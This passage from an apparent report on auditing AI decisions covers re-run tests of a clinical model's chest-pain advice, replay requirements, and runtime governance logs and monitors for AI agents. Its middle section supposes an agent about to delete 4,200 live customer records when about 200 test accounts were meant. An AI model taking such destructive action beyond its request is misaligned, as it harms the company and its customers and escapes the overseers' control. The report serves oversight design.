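- **Diagnoses considered.** Add pain that tears through to the back and a different blood pressure in each arm. If the model still doesn't take a tear in the aorta seriously, its place in line 6 means little. If it does, the model can recognize the condition, but it may not have considered it for this man.
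- **Missing inputs.** Fill in the left-arm blood pressure, first with a normal value and then with a worrying one. If the advice changes, the doctor should have measured it before the man left.
- **Reconsider if.** Add each trigger to the case and see whether the model changes its advice. This is the most direct of the tests, because the line is already a prediction about what the model would do.
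- **Uncertainty.** If the model puts the chance of a heart attack at 1%, no number of repeat runs can verify the figure. The hospital needs the outcomes of many patients who received similar estimates.

### What a re-run costs and requires

The computing for these tests is cheap. In Wu and colleagues' load tests, 749 transactions with a small model cost $28.04, or about 3.7 cents each. At that price, testing four cited facts one at a time would take 120 runs (20 original, 80 changed and 20 reworded) and cost about $4.50. Testing every combination of the four would take 320 runs (20 for each of 16 versions of the case) and cost about $12. Testing every combination of ten facts would take 1,024 versions and cost about $767. A larger model would cost more, and paying a clinician to check the edits could easily cost more than the computing. A hospital could test a sample of cases, plus any that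 ended badly.

The record has to contain enough information to repeat the decision. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six requirements: the exact model version, the full inputs and available tools, the settings that control randomness, what any monitor could see, the permissions and policies in force, and enough to recreate what the tools returned. It rates the replay of each recorded decision as possible, degraded or impossible.

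Tools need particular care because, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) explains, running an agent against its saved search results tests something different from letting it search again. If the laboratory revised the man's troponin on 13 May, a fresh search would return the revised value, and the test would no longer be of the advice originally given.

A model that runs on a provider's shared computers can give different answers to identical inputs, because the arithmetic varies slightly with the number of requests the computers process together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often a repeated run matches the original instead of claiming to reproduce it. It also reports that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated itself exactly. A hospital that depends on a provider should run its tests soon after the decision, since the provider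 may retire the model before a lawsuit begins.

### An agent about to delete database records

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to remove old test accounts, and the agent is about to delete 4,200 customer records from a live database. The entries for the request, versions, inputs and times still apply. The list of diagnoses becomes a single question, whether these really are test accounts. The options matter more here, because the agent could archive the records, mark them as inactive, test the deletion on a copy or ask somebody.

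Software can check much more here than in the hospital, where comparable facts about a patient would be hard to establish. It can count the affected records, confirm that the agent is connected to the live database, restore a backup to see whether it works, and run the command on a copy. These checks replace the model's assurances about the same facts.

The "reconsider if" line has to become a condition for stopping, because a warning after a permanent deletion is useless. For example, the software might refuse to continue if the request mentioned about 200 accounts and the command would remove 4,200. The record must also exist before the action is taken. Chang and Chang's central rule is that a system makes no lasting change without a record that contains a verdict, and ClinGuard authorizes nothing if it can't write to its log.

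Responsibility is harder to trace because one agent may have received the task from another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) links each record to the original request, the record of the agent that passed on the task, and the policy clause that allowed the action. A record that named only the last agent wouldn't show which person had asked for the deletion, or whether that person had meant the live database.

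*Brain API* (2026) compares a fuller record with the log of an ordinary permission checker, which contains one request and whether the checker allowed it. An auditor could answer all six of the paper's questions from the record alone but only two from the log alone, mainly because the log contains no alternatives. The designers chose those questions. Their record also lets an auditor confirm only that the system took the highest-ranked option the policy allowed. If the system had wrongly ranked deletion above archiving, the record would still pass that check.

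### Practical objections

**Volume.** Storage is a minor problem. In ClinGuard's tests, 100,000 log entries took up 48.4 megabytes, or under 500 bytes each. Those entries are mostly hashes and links, but even at 20 kilobytes each, 100,000 full records would need only two gigabytes. Deciding which events to investigate is harder, especially when agents take thousands of steps. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trained a program to predict which logged events would matter most if someone changed them and reran the agents. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the program's top five choices included 93% of the events a reference method had marked as important.

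**Privacy.** A complete copy of the inputs would duplicate sensitive parts of the chart. ClinGuard instead stores links to the chart and a hash of the inputs. It also bars names, birth dates and record numbers from searches of outside evidence sources, and its incident reports use hashes in place of the patient's story. A hash can show that somebody changed a troponin result but can't recover the old value, so this works only if the EHR keeps every version. Free-text explanations are also a privacy risk because a model may mention an employer or a relative.

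**Trade secrets.** Huang and colleagues warn that competitors could copy a model by training on its full reasoning traces. They propose splitting each trace among several auditors so that none can reconstruct the whole. Splitting protects the developer but makes omissions harder to find, because an auditor who sees one fragment can't tell whether a diagnosis is missing from the rest. The record for the man with chest pain avoids most of this problem because it contains no raw chain of thought. The re-run tests need only inputs and outputs, so a hospital can do them without learning how the model works.

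**Retention.** A hospital could keep the decision record for as long as the chart, well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum. But if the hospital must eventually delete patient data, this requirement conflicts with keeping a log that nobody may edit. ClinGuard stores each log entry separately from its decision record, so a hospital could delete the record when its retention period ends and leave the chain of hashes intact.

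**Rarely read records.** A record that people rarely open can still be useful if software can search it, which depends on how the developer organizes it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) asked an AI auditor to find particular pieces of evidence in 44 records of agents developing financial strategies. The auditor found all of them when the files were ordered by stage and linked together, 43.2% when the same files had no such order, and 27.6% when it had only the final outputs. Finding evidence is easier than judging it, though, and difficult cases still have to go to a person. In ClinGuard's load test, the software escalated or vetoed all 674 analysed transactions, partly because the test data lacked required forms. Hospital staff who received that many referrals would probably soon treat them like the drug alerts in Riyadh.
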